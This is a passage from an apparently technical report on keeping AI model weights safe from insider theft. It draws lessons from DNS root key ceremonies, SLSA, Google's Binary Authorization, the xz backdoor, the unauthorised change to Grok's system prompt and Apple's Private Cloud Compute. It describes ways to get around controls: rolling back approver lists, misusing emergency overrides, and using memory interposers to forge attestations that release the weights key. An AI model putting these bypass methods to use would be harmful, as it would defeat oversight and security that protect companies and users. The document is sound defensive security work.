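IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides the access needed to use the root zone's key-signing key among people with different roles. A ceremony administrator runs the key ceremony but may not enter the ceremony room without an internal witness, who records any departure from the script. Safe controllers each know the combination of one safe and need an escort to reach it. The crypto officers, seven for each site, come from the internet's technical community. They must have no ties to ICANN, to its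 affiliate that operates the signing key, or to Verisign, which maintains the root zone. Each officer keeps the key to a deposit box containing a smart card.

A signing ceremony then goes roughly as follows:

1. The administrator and a witness take two safe controllers into the safe room. One controller opens the safe that holds the HSMs, and the other opens the safe that holds the deposit boxes.
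2. The officers open their boxes. Each box needs the officer's own key and a guard key that the administrator holds.
3. The HSM reads three officers' cards, one after another, and becomes active.
4. The participants check the request from Verisign. A Verisign representative whom they know reads out its hash, or the signing software confirms that the request follows on from the previous one.
5. The HSM signs, and the administrator exports the result.
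6. The administrator deactivates the HSM. The equipment and cards go back into sealed bags and then into the safes.

The procedure calls for at least nine people at a signing, including a technician and a second witness. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* also lists an auditor and several others, and says that IANA tries to bring four officers in case one cannot take part. Reading the hash aloud gives everyone a check that doesn't depend on the signing computer's screen, and Bybit's signers had no such check.

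IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers to stay present while the HSM is active. It also sets the PIN of every card to 11223344. Because the policy is public, the PIN keeps nobody out, and the cards' security depends on the boxes, the safes and the people watching.

IANA also uses secret sharing for disaster recovery. It encrypts the backup copies of the root key under a master key, which the HSM exports only in seven shares. Any five shares can rebuild the master key, and no person or organisation may hold the whole key. Seven further volunteers each keep one share in a bank deposit box or similar place, and must prove once a year that they still have it. Five dishonest volunteers would still need one of the encrypted backups, which are in the safes at the two sites.

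The ceremony also limits how far ahead anyone can sign. Each ceremony normally produces signatures for the next quarter, divided into nine slots of about ten days, and no signature is valid for more than 21 days.

Outsiders can check much of this. Staff write the script beforehand, IANA streams the event, and members of the public may ask to attend. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 58* (2025) lists the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the signing logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its hash.

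### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, a day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo discovered that one of the two safes would not open. Schneier (2020) reports in *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* that part of the lock would not retract. Kim Davies, the head of IANA, postponed the ceremony. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, a message to the community, Davies (2020) raised the possibility of moving it to Culpeper, where IANA has a complete replica of the facility.

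A locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020). On 15 February, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and the ceremony would start at midnight UTC, about three days late. The delay did little harm because the signatures were for the quarter beginning in April.

The pandemic was harder to deal with, because the officers could not travel. In March, IANA asked the community about using three officers' cards without the officers present, either by having them send in their box keys or by drilling the boxes. On the mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that opening the boxes in the officers' absence "will shatter confidence" in the arrangement.

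In 2020, IANA held a root zone key-signing ceremony in which staff acted for four officers who had sent in their keys. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes the plan for 23 April, which moved the ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo and kept attendance to a minimum. The Register reports that ICANN's board approved the plan and that the ceremony was to cover nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when the next normal one could take place. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), in-person ceremonies resumed only in 2022.

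In April 2020, the HSM read three genuine cards and became active as usual. The officers had agreed by sending their keys, but the independent people whom the design puts in the room were missing, and no smart-card reader can detect their absence.

The current rules keep this option. If the officers cannot attend and time is short, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to film the event, make formal statements about it and drill the deposit boxes. Since the PIN is public, staff can use a card from a drilled box without its officer. If neither site is usable, staff may also generate a temporary root key in another HSM elsewhere and publish it.

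Emergency overrides are recorded ways to act without the normal approvals when waiting would do harm. Because these overrides exist, the officers cannot absolutely veto the use of the key. Misusing the key without the officers would still be conspicuous, because someone would have to drill metal boxes on camera or persuade the world to accept a new key.

### The key change of October 2026

IANA has also had to replace the root key itself, most recently in October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, the new key began signing at 14:00 UTC on 11 October. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, though it was still assessing reports that some systems were affected. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

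This was only the second change since the root acquired its first key in 2010. The first was in 2018, a year late, because measurements had suggested that some resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, might not be ready. Wessels and Arends explain that the original plan was to change the key every three years, but the pandemic interfered. IANA then generated a new key in 2023 but had to abandon it because the manufacturer no longer supported its HSMs. The team switched to another vendor's HSMs and made a new key in 2024.

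IANA published that key in January 2025, 21 months before its first use. Resolvers that update automatically receive the new key in a set signed by the old one and wait for a period before trusting it, so administrators do not have to install it by hand on each resolver. The waiting period gives people time to notice a key that should not be there. The operators can still postpone or reverse the change until the old key is revoked.

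### Protecting the list of approvers

The list of officers who approve use of the root key is less protected than the key itself. IANA's staff maintain the list. According to the 2022 procedure, replacing an officer requires the administrator, a witness, a safe controller, and the departing and new officers. The other six officers have no vote. Changes to the policy itself need approval from the operator's policy committee. Public scrutiny partly compensates for the weaker protection, because engineers around the world watch the ceremonies and would probably ask about an unfamiliar officer. An AI company has no such audience when it changes its list of approvers, so it needs a machine to enforce the rule for changing the list.

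If the administrator in the running example can edit the list of approved signers, they can register a spare security key under an invented name and sign the new software version with both devices, meeting the threshold of two alone. Requiring a manager's approval for edits to the list doesn't solve the problem if the administrator can also edit the record of who the managers are. The same problem arises with any added rule that the administrator can change.

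The signing rule from the first section solves this problem, because people on the current list must sign any new list. Porechna's scheme similarly requires the quorum to approve replacing a member's key or changing the policy.

The first list has no earlier approvers to sign it, so it has to come from a ceremony at which the approvers enrol their devices in front of each other, check the list's hash and watch the key service store it. The DNS procedure is a good model for this. Setting up the first HSM at a site takes all seven officers and all seven holders of recovery shares, although a normal signing needs only three officers.

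Requiring the same number of signatures for every kind of change is dangerous because the people who can approve a routine change can also change the approval rules. Bybit's wallet needed three signatures for an ordinary transfer, and three signatures were also enough to replace the program that counted them. Similarly, if two of five approvers can add a software version and also change the list of approvers, two dishonest approvers can remove the other three and keep control permanently.

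The list should therefore contain a second, higher threshold for changes to the rules. Let $k_t$ be the number of signatures needed to change the approved software and $m_t$ the number needed to change anything else. The number of signatures required for a new list is

$$q(L_t, L_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} k_t & \text{if only the approved software changes} \\ m_t & \text{if the approvers, } k_t \text{ or } m_t \text{ change} \end{cases}$$

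with $m_t > k_t$. The second line has to include $m_t$ itself, or two people could lower it first and rewrite the list afterwards.

With five approvers, a company might set $k_t$ to 2 and $m_t$ to 4. Two dishonest approvers could still add a version that leaks the weights, but they could not remove their colleagues, and any two of the other three could take the version off the list. A high $m_t$ also increases the risk of deadlock. If two approvers lose their keys for good, the remaining three can approve software but can never replace the missing people. If $m_t$ were 5, one lost key would cause the same problem.

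Three other routes around the rule need closing:

- An administrator might restore last month's backup of the key service, which brings back an old list with a departed colleague's key on it. The signatures on that list are still valid. The key service needs a counter in hardware that only goes up, so that it can reject any list older than the latest one it has accepted.
- The company will want an emergency override. If the administrator can use it alone, the real threshold is one. Following the DNS example, using the override should need several people, leave evidence that nobody can quietly remove, and have only a temporary effect until a normal quorum can meet.
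- The backup of the weights key must be at least as hard to use as the original. If one person can decrypt it, the approved list offers no protection. Splitting the backup's key into shares, as IANA does, deals with this.

The DNS ceremony does not fully transfer to AI, because a model's key service has to run all day and cannot be kept switched off in a safe. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a proposal on the security blog Unmitigated Risk for companies that issue website certificates, addresses a similar problem. It argues that guarded buildings are not enough, because attackers are more likely to compromise signing keys remotely than to steal them physically. In its design, a custodian such as an HSM automatically releases the signing key to attested software, much as the key service does in the running example. The company updates the public list of acceptable software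 "through a documented process".

Machines can therefore release keys at any hour, and people need to meet the quorum only when the list changes. The key service should check the approvers' signatures itself, inside hardware that the administrator cannot reconfigure, because an administrator can ignore a process that is only documented. If the administrator then submits a list that includes the invented colleague, the key service finds only one of the four valid signatures it requires and keeps the old list.

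## How can peer review become a condition for running code?

An approver cannot tell from a hash whether anyone besides the author has read the software. That information is in the software's provenance, a signed record of its source code, who reviewed it and which system built it. A company can make review a condition for running code by having a machine check this record and withhold keys from any software that lacks one.

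### From a commit to the key

Suppose the new version of the inference software starts as a small change on a developer's laptop. Programmers keep source code in a repository, usually with a tool called Git, and save each change as a commit. Git identifies a commit by a hash that covers all the files and the previous commit's hash, so a signature on the latest commit also covers the history before it.

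People and machines then sign the change. The table's last column shows what each signature stops a dishonest administrator from doing with the ten lines of code that leak the weights.

| Step | Who signs | What the signature covers | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | The developer | The commit's hash | Submitting the ten lines under a colleague's name |
| Review | A second person | The hash of the final commit, plus the repository and branch | Adding the lines without anyone else seeing them |
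| Build and provenance record | The build system | The commit, the build settings and the hash of the finished program | Compiling the program from a private copy that contains the lines |
| Deployment decision | Approvers on the current list | The hashes of the old and new lists | Putting a version into service alone |
| Measurement | The server's security hardware | The hash of what the server loaded, plus a fresh random number | Starting a different program after the approval |

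The build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished program, has to sign the provenance record itself. Otherwise, the only evidence of which source went into the program would be the developer's word. The build system should also calculate the measurement that a server running the program will report, because the hardware typically measures a whole virtual machine image rather than a single file.

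The key service then has to connect these records. Let $c$ be a commit, $b$ a program, $m$ the measurement in the server's attestation and $L_t$ the current list of approved software. The service releases the key only if it can find a $c$ and a $b$ for which

$$\mathrm{reviewed}(c) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{built}(c,b) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{measure}(b) = m \;\wedge\; m \in L_t$$

Here $\mathrm{reviewed}(c)$ means that two different people have signed commit $c$, one as author and one as reviewer, and $\mathrm{built}(c,b)$ means that the build system has signed a record tracing program $b$ to that commit.

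Suppose the administrator compiles the leaking version on their own computer, and a careless second approver signs the list that includes its measurement. The key service still withholds the key because no build record links that measurement to a reviewed commit. The complete chain therefore protects the weights where the signing rule alone would fail.

Checking every record inside an HSM would be awkward. SLSA, an industry specification for software supply chains, describes an alternative called a verification summary. A separate program checks all the records and signs one statement of the result, which the key service can verify easily. Whoever controls that program can approve anything, so it needs the same protection as the key service.

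### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google runs a check of this kind, called Binary Authorization for Borg, on its own servers, and announced a white paper about it in *Protecting programmatic access to user data* (2019). Borg is the software that decides which programs run on which of Google's machines. Google wanted to stop an employee acting alone, or an outsider using that employee's account, from deploying a program to read user data. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that the company launches more than four billion containers, or packaged programs, a week.

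Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the check works. Each program on Borg runs under a service identity, which other services use to decide what data to give it. When somebody submits a program, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy for the identity it would run under. If the program fails, the controller does not issue the certificate that would prove the identity, and Borg does not start the program. The check applies even to employees who otherwise have permission to deploy.

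By default, the policy has three requirements. Google must be able to trace the program to readable source code through a provenance record signed by the build system. The source must come from a specified place in Google's main repository, where changes normally need approval from at least one engineer other than the author. The program's configuration must go through the same process, so nobody can change a setting at deployment without review. Each service's owners can adjust its policy, but only through a code change that someone else reviews.

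The second requirement gives only indirect evidence of review. The policy checks that the code is in the right place, which Google says "generally implies" that someone reviewed it. If a person could write to that place without review, their code would still pass. The check also relies on trusting anyone who can alter Borg's controller. Google says it guards the enforcing systems with strict automated requirements and extra manual controls, but gives no details.

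Unreviewed code can still run at Google, with restrictions. Test and development jobs that cannot reach sensitive data need fewer controls, and some services require only that the source be traceable. Google keeps that source for at least 18 months, even if the developer never submitted it to the main repository. An AI company could similarly let engineers run unreviewed inference software with a small test model while the key service withholds the key to the real weights.

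In an emergency, a developer can override the check by setting a flag and giving a reason. The system logs the reason and a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google does not mention a second approver. Investigating afterwards may be enough when someone is repairing an email service at night, but it works poorly for releasing a weights key, because a thief who has copied the weights no longer needs access.

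The system also rechecks running programs at least once a day, for instance to find any that no longer meet an updated policy, and alerts their owners. A service that releases keys needs an equivalent check, because taking a bad version off the approved list stops new releases of the key, but servers that already have the key keep it until someone shuts them down.

Google first recruited a few service owners who saw a benefit in the check, and later made it mandatory. One benefit was that the system automated checks for financial-reporting law that staff had done by hand. Google already had one main repository, one build system and a habit of code review, which made the change much easier than it would be for most companies. According to Lees and Chuvakin, Google at first reported violations without blocking anything, but operations staff ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing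 them. Google now typically tests the rules briefly, then enforces them from the start of a new project.

Other companies can build a similar check. Kubernetes, the widely used open-source counterpart to Borg, does not by itself verify who built or signed a program. *Kube Policies BinauthZ* describes an add-on by the payments company Block that checks signatures and attestations before a program enters the company's clusters.

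Two gaps in Google's system matter for AI. Google often cannot apply its review standard to every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it imports. It also exempts some work that is poorly suited to human review, including the iterative development of machine-learning code, relying instead on "alternative controls" that it does not describe. AI researchers work this way, often changing an experiment several times a day, and many experiments need the real weights.

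### What SLSA asks for

Google put key ideas from its system into SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 and added a Source track, which covers how people write and review code (SLSA, 2025). The older Build track covers how machines turn that code into a program.

The Build track has three levels. At level 1, a provenance record exists but may be unsigned. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs it. At level 3, the platform must keep builds from influencing one another and prevent the code it is building from accessing its signing key.

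An attack on 11 May 2026 exploited the difference between levels 2 and 3. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of programming libraries. They proposed a code change from outside the project, and a badly configured test ran it with the project's privileges. The code planted altered files in a cache that TanStack's release process later used. During the release, those files read an access token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

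The malicious packages carried valid provenance that named the correct repository and release process, so a user who checked for the expected build system would have accepted them. Two-person review of the source would not have helped, since the attackers' code never entered the source. A level 3 platform would have isolated the cache and blocked the attack. The one visible sign of trouble was that packages appeared even though both release runs had failed after a test caught a problem. According to SLSA, an alert for that combination could have detected the attack within minutes.

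Even at level 3, somebody controls the platform. On GitHub, the main hosting service for open-source code, developers currently reach level 3 by using a shared build procedure instead of writing their own, so they rely on whoever maintains it.

SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels for the other track. Level 1 requires a version control system such as Git. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite and a signed record of how each revision came about. At level 3, the hosting platform continuously enforces the organisation's chosen rules. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, the line of development that releases come from. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers if the organisation does not trust the author.

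Level 4 blocks several ways of tricking a reviewer. Approval must cover the final revision, so that an author can't show a colleague harmless code and alter it afterwards. It must also apply only to a specific repository and branch, so that nobody can get a change approved in a lax project and move it to a strict one. The platform must also show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do.

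The specification's threat analysis includes a subtler attack, in which an author proposes two commits together, one that adds malicious code and one that removes it. The reviewer sees the harmless net effect, but the malicious commit becomes part of the official history and someone could build from it. To prevent this, each commit must be reviewed separately, or the platform must combine the commits into one.

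SLSA gives mixed advice on reviewing automated changes. The Source track lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as a tool that updates third-party libraries, from two-person review. The threat analysis recommends reviewing robots' changes too, because an attacker who takes over an exempt robot can submit code that nobody else has reviewed. The stricter advice makes more sense for software that handles model weights, particularly as AI agents write more code.

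SLSA also requires weaker proof of identity than the signing rule does. An early draft called for authentication tied to a specific person and gave a hardware security key as an example. The current Source track requires the platform to authenticate people but doesn't specify how. The signed record is the platform's statement that two people agreed, so a dishonest platform administrator could fabricate such a record.

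SLSA acknowledges three problems that this step does not solve: two trusted people can collude, a malicious change can look harmless, and a reviewer can approve a change without reading it. An organisation can require more reviewers or more senior ones, but according to SLSA this will probably bring diminishing returns.

Under the specification, each user decides which repository, build platform and settings to accept. Changing those expectations gives an attacker as much power as changing the approved list in the running example. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, from the earlier version 1.0, describes an attacker who changes the expectations to accept a malicious repository, and recommends two-person review of all changes to them.

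### Compiling the same source more than once

A single build system can misreport its output, with or without an intruder's interference. Reproducible builds are the usual remedy. Several parties compile the same source on separate machines and compare hashes. If the build is reproducible, machines that work correctly produce bit-for-bit identical files.

Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. For example, a compiler may write the current time into the program, or process files in a different order on each machine. Developers have to remove all such differences first. The key service can then require agreement from at least $q$ builders on the hash $h$ of the finished program:

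$$\#\{\, j : H(\mathrm{Build}_j(c)) = h \,\} \;\geq\; q$$

This check would have exposed the TanStack attack if the packages were reproducible, because a rebuilder with a clean cache would have produced a different file. SLSA notes that even without matching hashes, users who download from a rebuilder avoid a compromise of the original build system.

Agreement among the builders shows that the program came from the stated source, but not that the source is safe. The builders must also be independent, because if they all use the same infected compiler, they will all produce the same infected program. Inference software is harder to check because it usually includes closed-source libraries from the GPU vendor. An AI company cannot recompile those, so its builders can only check that they all used the same file.

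### Distrust's stricter proposal

The security firm Distrust has designed Trove, a system to protect the keys that sign cryptocurrency transactions. Distrust's *Threat Model* assumes that at least one member of the production team, and at least one maintainer of the outside software in use, is always compromised. It sets out four levels of defence, of which the second, aimed at insiders, is the most useful for a weights key service.

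At level 2, the author signs the code, and a separate expert signs it after a security review. A common authority certifies both signers' keys so that colleagues can recognise them. In Distrust's plan for internal software, engineers sign both commits and reviews on their own computers, and the build systems reject code without valid signatures. The rules also require that private keys never enter the memory of a networked machine, so each engineer needs a smart card or similar device. An administrator of the source platform can then delete a review but cannot forge one.

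Distrust also requires several parties "with no management overlay" to build the software, sign it and compare hashes. In its example, the IT department does one build and another runs on the infrastructure team's systems. Production machines accept only software that more than one build system has signed.

| | Binary Authorization for Borg | SLSA at its highest levels | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
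| Evidence of review | The code is where reviewed code normally goes | A record signed by the source platform | Signatures from the author's and reviewer's own devices |
| Builds | One, on an isolated system | One, on an isolated platform | Several, under separate management |
| Who could fake a review? | Whoever controls the repository or the check | Whoever controls the source platform | Whoever can certify engineers' keys |
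| Check before running | Borg's controller | Left to the user's policy | Production machines require several builders' signatures |

The separate managers are meant to prevent one person from ordering both teams to sign, but the teams still report to the same chief executive. A fully independent builder would have to come from outside the company and would need access to source code that the company may regard as a trade secret. An auditor working on the company's premises might be a workable compromise.

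Distrust's design also protects the machine that rebuilds a key from its shares, which is the weak point of secret sharing. In Trove, that machine is an isolated environment, or enclave, which must first attest that it runs an image several parties have built and signed. Each shareholder can therefore check the software before contributing a share. The shareholders encrypt their shares to a key that only this enclave holds, and the enclave restores the signing key in its own memory. An AI company could use the same procedure to restore its backup weights key.

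All this would take a great deal of engineering time, and Distrust's documents describe a design but don't report any experience of running it. The personal signatures are probably worth adopting first, because they need only devices that many engineers already carry and they prevent the source platform's administrators from forging a review.

### The xz backdoor

The 2024 attack on xz, a compression library used across Linux, is a hard test for any scheme based on review, because the attacker was one of the project's maintainers. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone calling themselves Jia Tan became one. Jia Tan sent harmless patches from October 2021, including one that appeared to fix a problem with reproducible builds. Other accounts, which were probably fake, complained to the maintainer, Lasse Collin, about slow progress and urged him to hand over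 control. Collin told them that the project was an unpaid hobby and that he was struggling with his mental health. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the repository directly.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that most of the backdoor's code was in the repository, hidden in two files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributions download and compile. Once active, the backdoor let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Freund, a software developer, found it because remote logins on his system had become slow. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

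Building from the repository would have stopped this version of the attack. So would a provenance record for the release archive, if distributions had rejected archives that did not match the repository. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day Freund privately reported the backdoor. But Jia Tan could also write to the repository. If distributions had already been building from it, Jia Tan would presumably have tried to hide the activating script there, where only a reviewer could have stopped it.

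A second reviewer might have asked about the test files. Freund noticed that no test in the first backdoored version used them. But the project's documentation had explained for years that many such files were made by hand and had no readable source, which gave a reviewer an excuse not to look closely. Collin may also have missed another act of sabotage. In February 2024, a change with a subtle typo disabled a security feature, and the repository lists Collin as its committer. Either he overlooked the typo or Jia Tan forged his name, and personal signatures would have shown which.

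The attacker may also have controlled several accounts and could have used one of them as the second reviewer. A company can prevent this by enrolling its reviewers in person, but volunteers on an open-source project may never meet. A hardware key would have proved only that the same person was signing as Jia Tan each time.

Reproducible builds would not have caught the backdoor if every builder had started from the same release archive, because each would have produced the same infected library under the same conditions. Builders would have found a mismatch only if one of them had used the repository instead. The script made accidental discovery less likely by activating only on one common type of processor and only when building a package in Debian or RPM format, the two main formats for Linux.

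In the running example, a complete chain for the company's own code does not cover the libraries that come with it, because a SLSA level applies to one program and not to the components it depends on. Distrust's plan would fix each outside library at a version that someone has reviewed and fail any build that includes an unreviewed one. Reviewers would have a lot to read for a typical inference server, but the work becomes more feasible if the program that handles the decrypted weights is small and uses few libraries.

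### Grok's changed prompt

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement, which dates the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. xAI also admitted that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

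xAI therefore had a review process, and the system that served Grok accepted a prompt that had not been through it. The deployment check is the step that should have caught this. If the servers had refused any prompt without a reviewer's signature, whoever made the change would have needed a colleague. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how someone had gained such extensive access, so it is hard to say which technical barrier was missing.

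Other steps in the chain would probably not have helped. Changing a prompt does not require a new build, so isolated or reproducible builds would not have detected the change. If the program loads its prompt from a database while running, its measurement stays the same when the prompt changes. Google's rule about configuration would not cover such a change, because it applies to settings that someone supplies at deployment. A daily recheck might also have come too late, since xAI fixed the problem after a few hours.

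xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, set up round-the-clock monitoring and add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. Publication lets outsiders criticise the prompts, but they have to take xAI's word that Grok uses the published version. An attestation that included the prompt's hash would give them a way to check.

### Prompts, settings and weights

Anything that changes what a model does, or where its data goes, needs to go through the same process as code. For example, an inference program may have a reasonable setting for where it sends diagnostic files. If someone changed that setting to an outside server and requested a full copy of memory, the program would leak the weights as effectively as the ten lines of code would, and its hash would stay the same.

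The approved list should therefore contain a hash for the whole package:

$$h = H\big(h_{\text{program}} \,\|\, h_{\text{settings}} \,\|\, h_{\text{prompt}} \,\|\, h_{\text{weights}}\big)$$

The server can measure all four parts before it requests the key, because it can hash the weights file while it is still encrypted. If someone substitutes a different prompt or an older set of weights, the combined hash no longer matches the list.

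Weights are harder to review than the other parts. A reviewer can read a prompt, but billions of numbers are even less readable than the test files in xz. Reviewers instead have to examine the training code, the record of the data and the results of tests on the finished model. The training system can sign a provenance record that connects these to the hash of the weights. The record would expose a swapped file, but not harmful behaviour that the tests did not cover.

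Prompts also change more often than programs, and a company will not want to restart its servers each time. The inference program can accept a new prompt while running if it first checks the author's and reviewer's signatures. That check is then as important as any other part of the program, because the server already holds the weights key and the key service can no longer withhold it. Before the administrator's new version goes on the list, its reviewers should confirm that the check is still there. If someone removes the check without review, the resulting build does not come from a reviewed commit, so the key service does not release the key.

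## Can administrators be shut out, and who checks those who change the software?

The signed list of approved software controls what a server may start, but an administrator may still be able to log in afterwards. Suppose the new inference version in the running example has passed every check and is serving users with the decrypted weights in memory. It stops responding, and the administrator logs in to the virtual machine to find out why. The administrator can then read whatever the program can read, including the weights. The company could have a colleague watch every such session, or it could build servers that nobody can log in to.

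### Servers without a login

Apple built such servers for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service it introduced in 2024 to run AI models that are too large for a phone. The models must read users' requests unencrypted, and Apple wanted to keep its own staff from seeing those requests. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why supervising administrators seemed inadequate. During an outage, administrators typically use a remote shell, a program for typing commands to a distant machine, and limits on that access are very hard to enforce while someone is using it. An administrator making a backup might copy personal data by accident. Criminals also steal administrators' credentials to get the same access.

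PCC servers, which Apple calls nodes, therefore have no remote shell and no interactive debugging tools. A node runs only code from a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave, the security processor in Apple's chips, loads the list so that nobody can change it while the node is running. The nodes also lack general-purpose logging, so staff receive only messages and measurements whose format Apple fixed and reviewed in advance. At every restart, the Secure Enclave generates new random keys for the node's data storage and keeps no copy of the old ones, which makes any leftover data unreadable. Staff presumably have to restart or replace faulty nodes that they would otherwise repair by hand.

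The user's device does the checking that the key service does in the running example:

1. The device asks for available nodes, and a load balancer (a machine that spreads work across servers) offers a small selection.
2. The device checks each node's certificate, which Apple issues only after inspecting the hardware.
3. It compares each node's attested measurements with the releases in a public log.
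4. It encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can open it.
5. A node decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

The load balancer never has a key that can decrypt the request. The user's device does the check, so an administrator who controlled every machine in the data centre still couldn't make a phone send data to unlisted software. Apple also writes the phone's operating system, so in principle it could ship an update that skips the check. But researchers can examine the operating system, so such a change is riskier for Apple than a quiet change on a server.

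Apple records the measurements of all PCC code in the log and publishes the software for outsiders to inspect. It may publish the software up to 90 days after the log entry, or sooner if an update replaces it. Until then, phones can send data to a logged version that no outsider has been able to examine.

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might still break into a few nodes. It therefore tries to prevent anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised node. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that a request is legitimate without identifying the user. Only a few nodes can read each request, so an attacker who breaks into one gets a small share of requests, from people the attacker did not choose.

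Spreading requests in this way does not protect model weights, because every server that runs a model needs the weights and a thief needs only one copy. An AI company could adopt the locked-down design of Apple's nodes, but it would have to protect all of its own servers equally well.

### The same service in Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to machines that Google operates (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Apple does not control the buildings that house these machines, and it replaced several of the original safeguards with others.

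| | PCC on Apple's hardware | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Apple's own chips | Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip |
| Who operates the machines | Apple | Google |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| What attestation relies on | Apple's Secure Enclave | At least two independent vendors' roots of trust, for components that could leak user data |
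| Record of genuine machines | A certificate for each inspected node | An append-only ledger of all the hardware |

This arrangement gives Google's technicians physical access to the machines but leaves software approval to Apple's engineers, who do not operate the machines. A dishonest Google employee could not get a version that leaks data accepted without help from someone at Apple. Because the arrangement also requires two roots of trust, stealing a single vendor's signing key should not be enough to fake an attestation.

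Apple uses more than confidential computing to keep Google's administrators out. It applies its rules on public inspection and privileged access to the firmware and the host operating system as well as to the protected virtual machine. The two companies developed an open-source version of the host software for this purpose, according to Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). The keys that decrypt requests sit in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input.

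So far, the evidence for this version comes mainly from the companies' own descriptions. Apple said at launch that it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

### Attacks by people who can touch the hardware

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) points out that confidential computing does not cover physical attacks, so customers must trust the cloud provider not to tamper with its own hardware. In 2025, academic researchers showed how cheaply someone could do such tampering.

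In three published attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, the attacker places a small device called an interposer between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the device for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000 in ordinary electronic parts. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works with DDR5 and defeats the newest protections from Intel and AMD. It also undermines attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on the processor beside them. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also have taken over the core of the host's operating system.

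Both TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit a weakness in these processors, which encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Removing the weakness requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, so servers already in use will still have it.

AMD declined to fix the problem. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD's protection does not cover physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same response to another attack on the motherboard. Intel did not plan to list the Battering RAM attack in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended an optional integrity check on newer processors as additional protection, and said customers should understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

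The vendors sometimes fix flaws outside their stated scope. In December 2025, AMD released fixes for a different flaw that required physical access to exploit, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update on processors it has already sold.

Some attacks do not need physical access. Tom's Hardware reports 2026 research in which a malicious cloud operator could read and alter protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes what appears to be the same flaw, for which AMD has released or scheduled fixes.

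In the running example, forged attestations are a bigger danger than memory reading, because the attacker never has to enter the company's data centre. An attacker could buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at home and use it to sign a false report. The report would contain the measurement of the approved inference software and a public key chosen by the attacker. The key service would find a genuine vendor certificate and an approved measurement, so it would send the weights key to the attacker. Approvers would have no chance to refuse, because the attack doesn't change the approved list.

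### Approving machines as well as software

The key service can block this attack by checking which machine sent the request. Every recent server processor with these protections has a unique identifier, and the vendor's certificates tie each attestation key to its processor. Sakurai, who works for a Japanese confidential-computing company, proposes a simple method in which the organisation that owns a server reads this identifier and signs a certificate for it. Before trusting an attestation, the verifier checks that the identifier in the vendor's evidence matches one in the owner's certificates.

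An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can lie about the software but cannot change which processor the vendor's certificate identifies. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines. The owner can also withdraw a certificate immediately when it sells a server or suspects tampering, without waiting for the vendor.

The list of machines needs the same protection as the list of software, or the administrator could add a server from home. If $D_t$ is the set of permitted machines, $d$ the identifier in the attestation and $m$ the measurement, the key service should require

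$$m \in L_t \;\wedge\; d \in D_t$$

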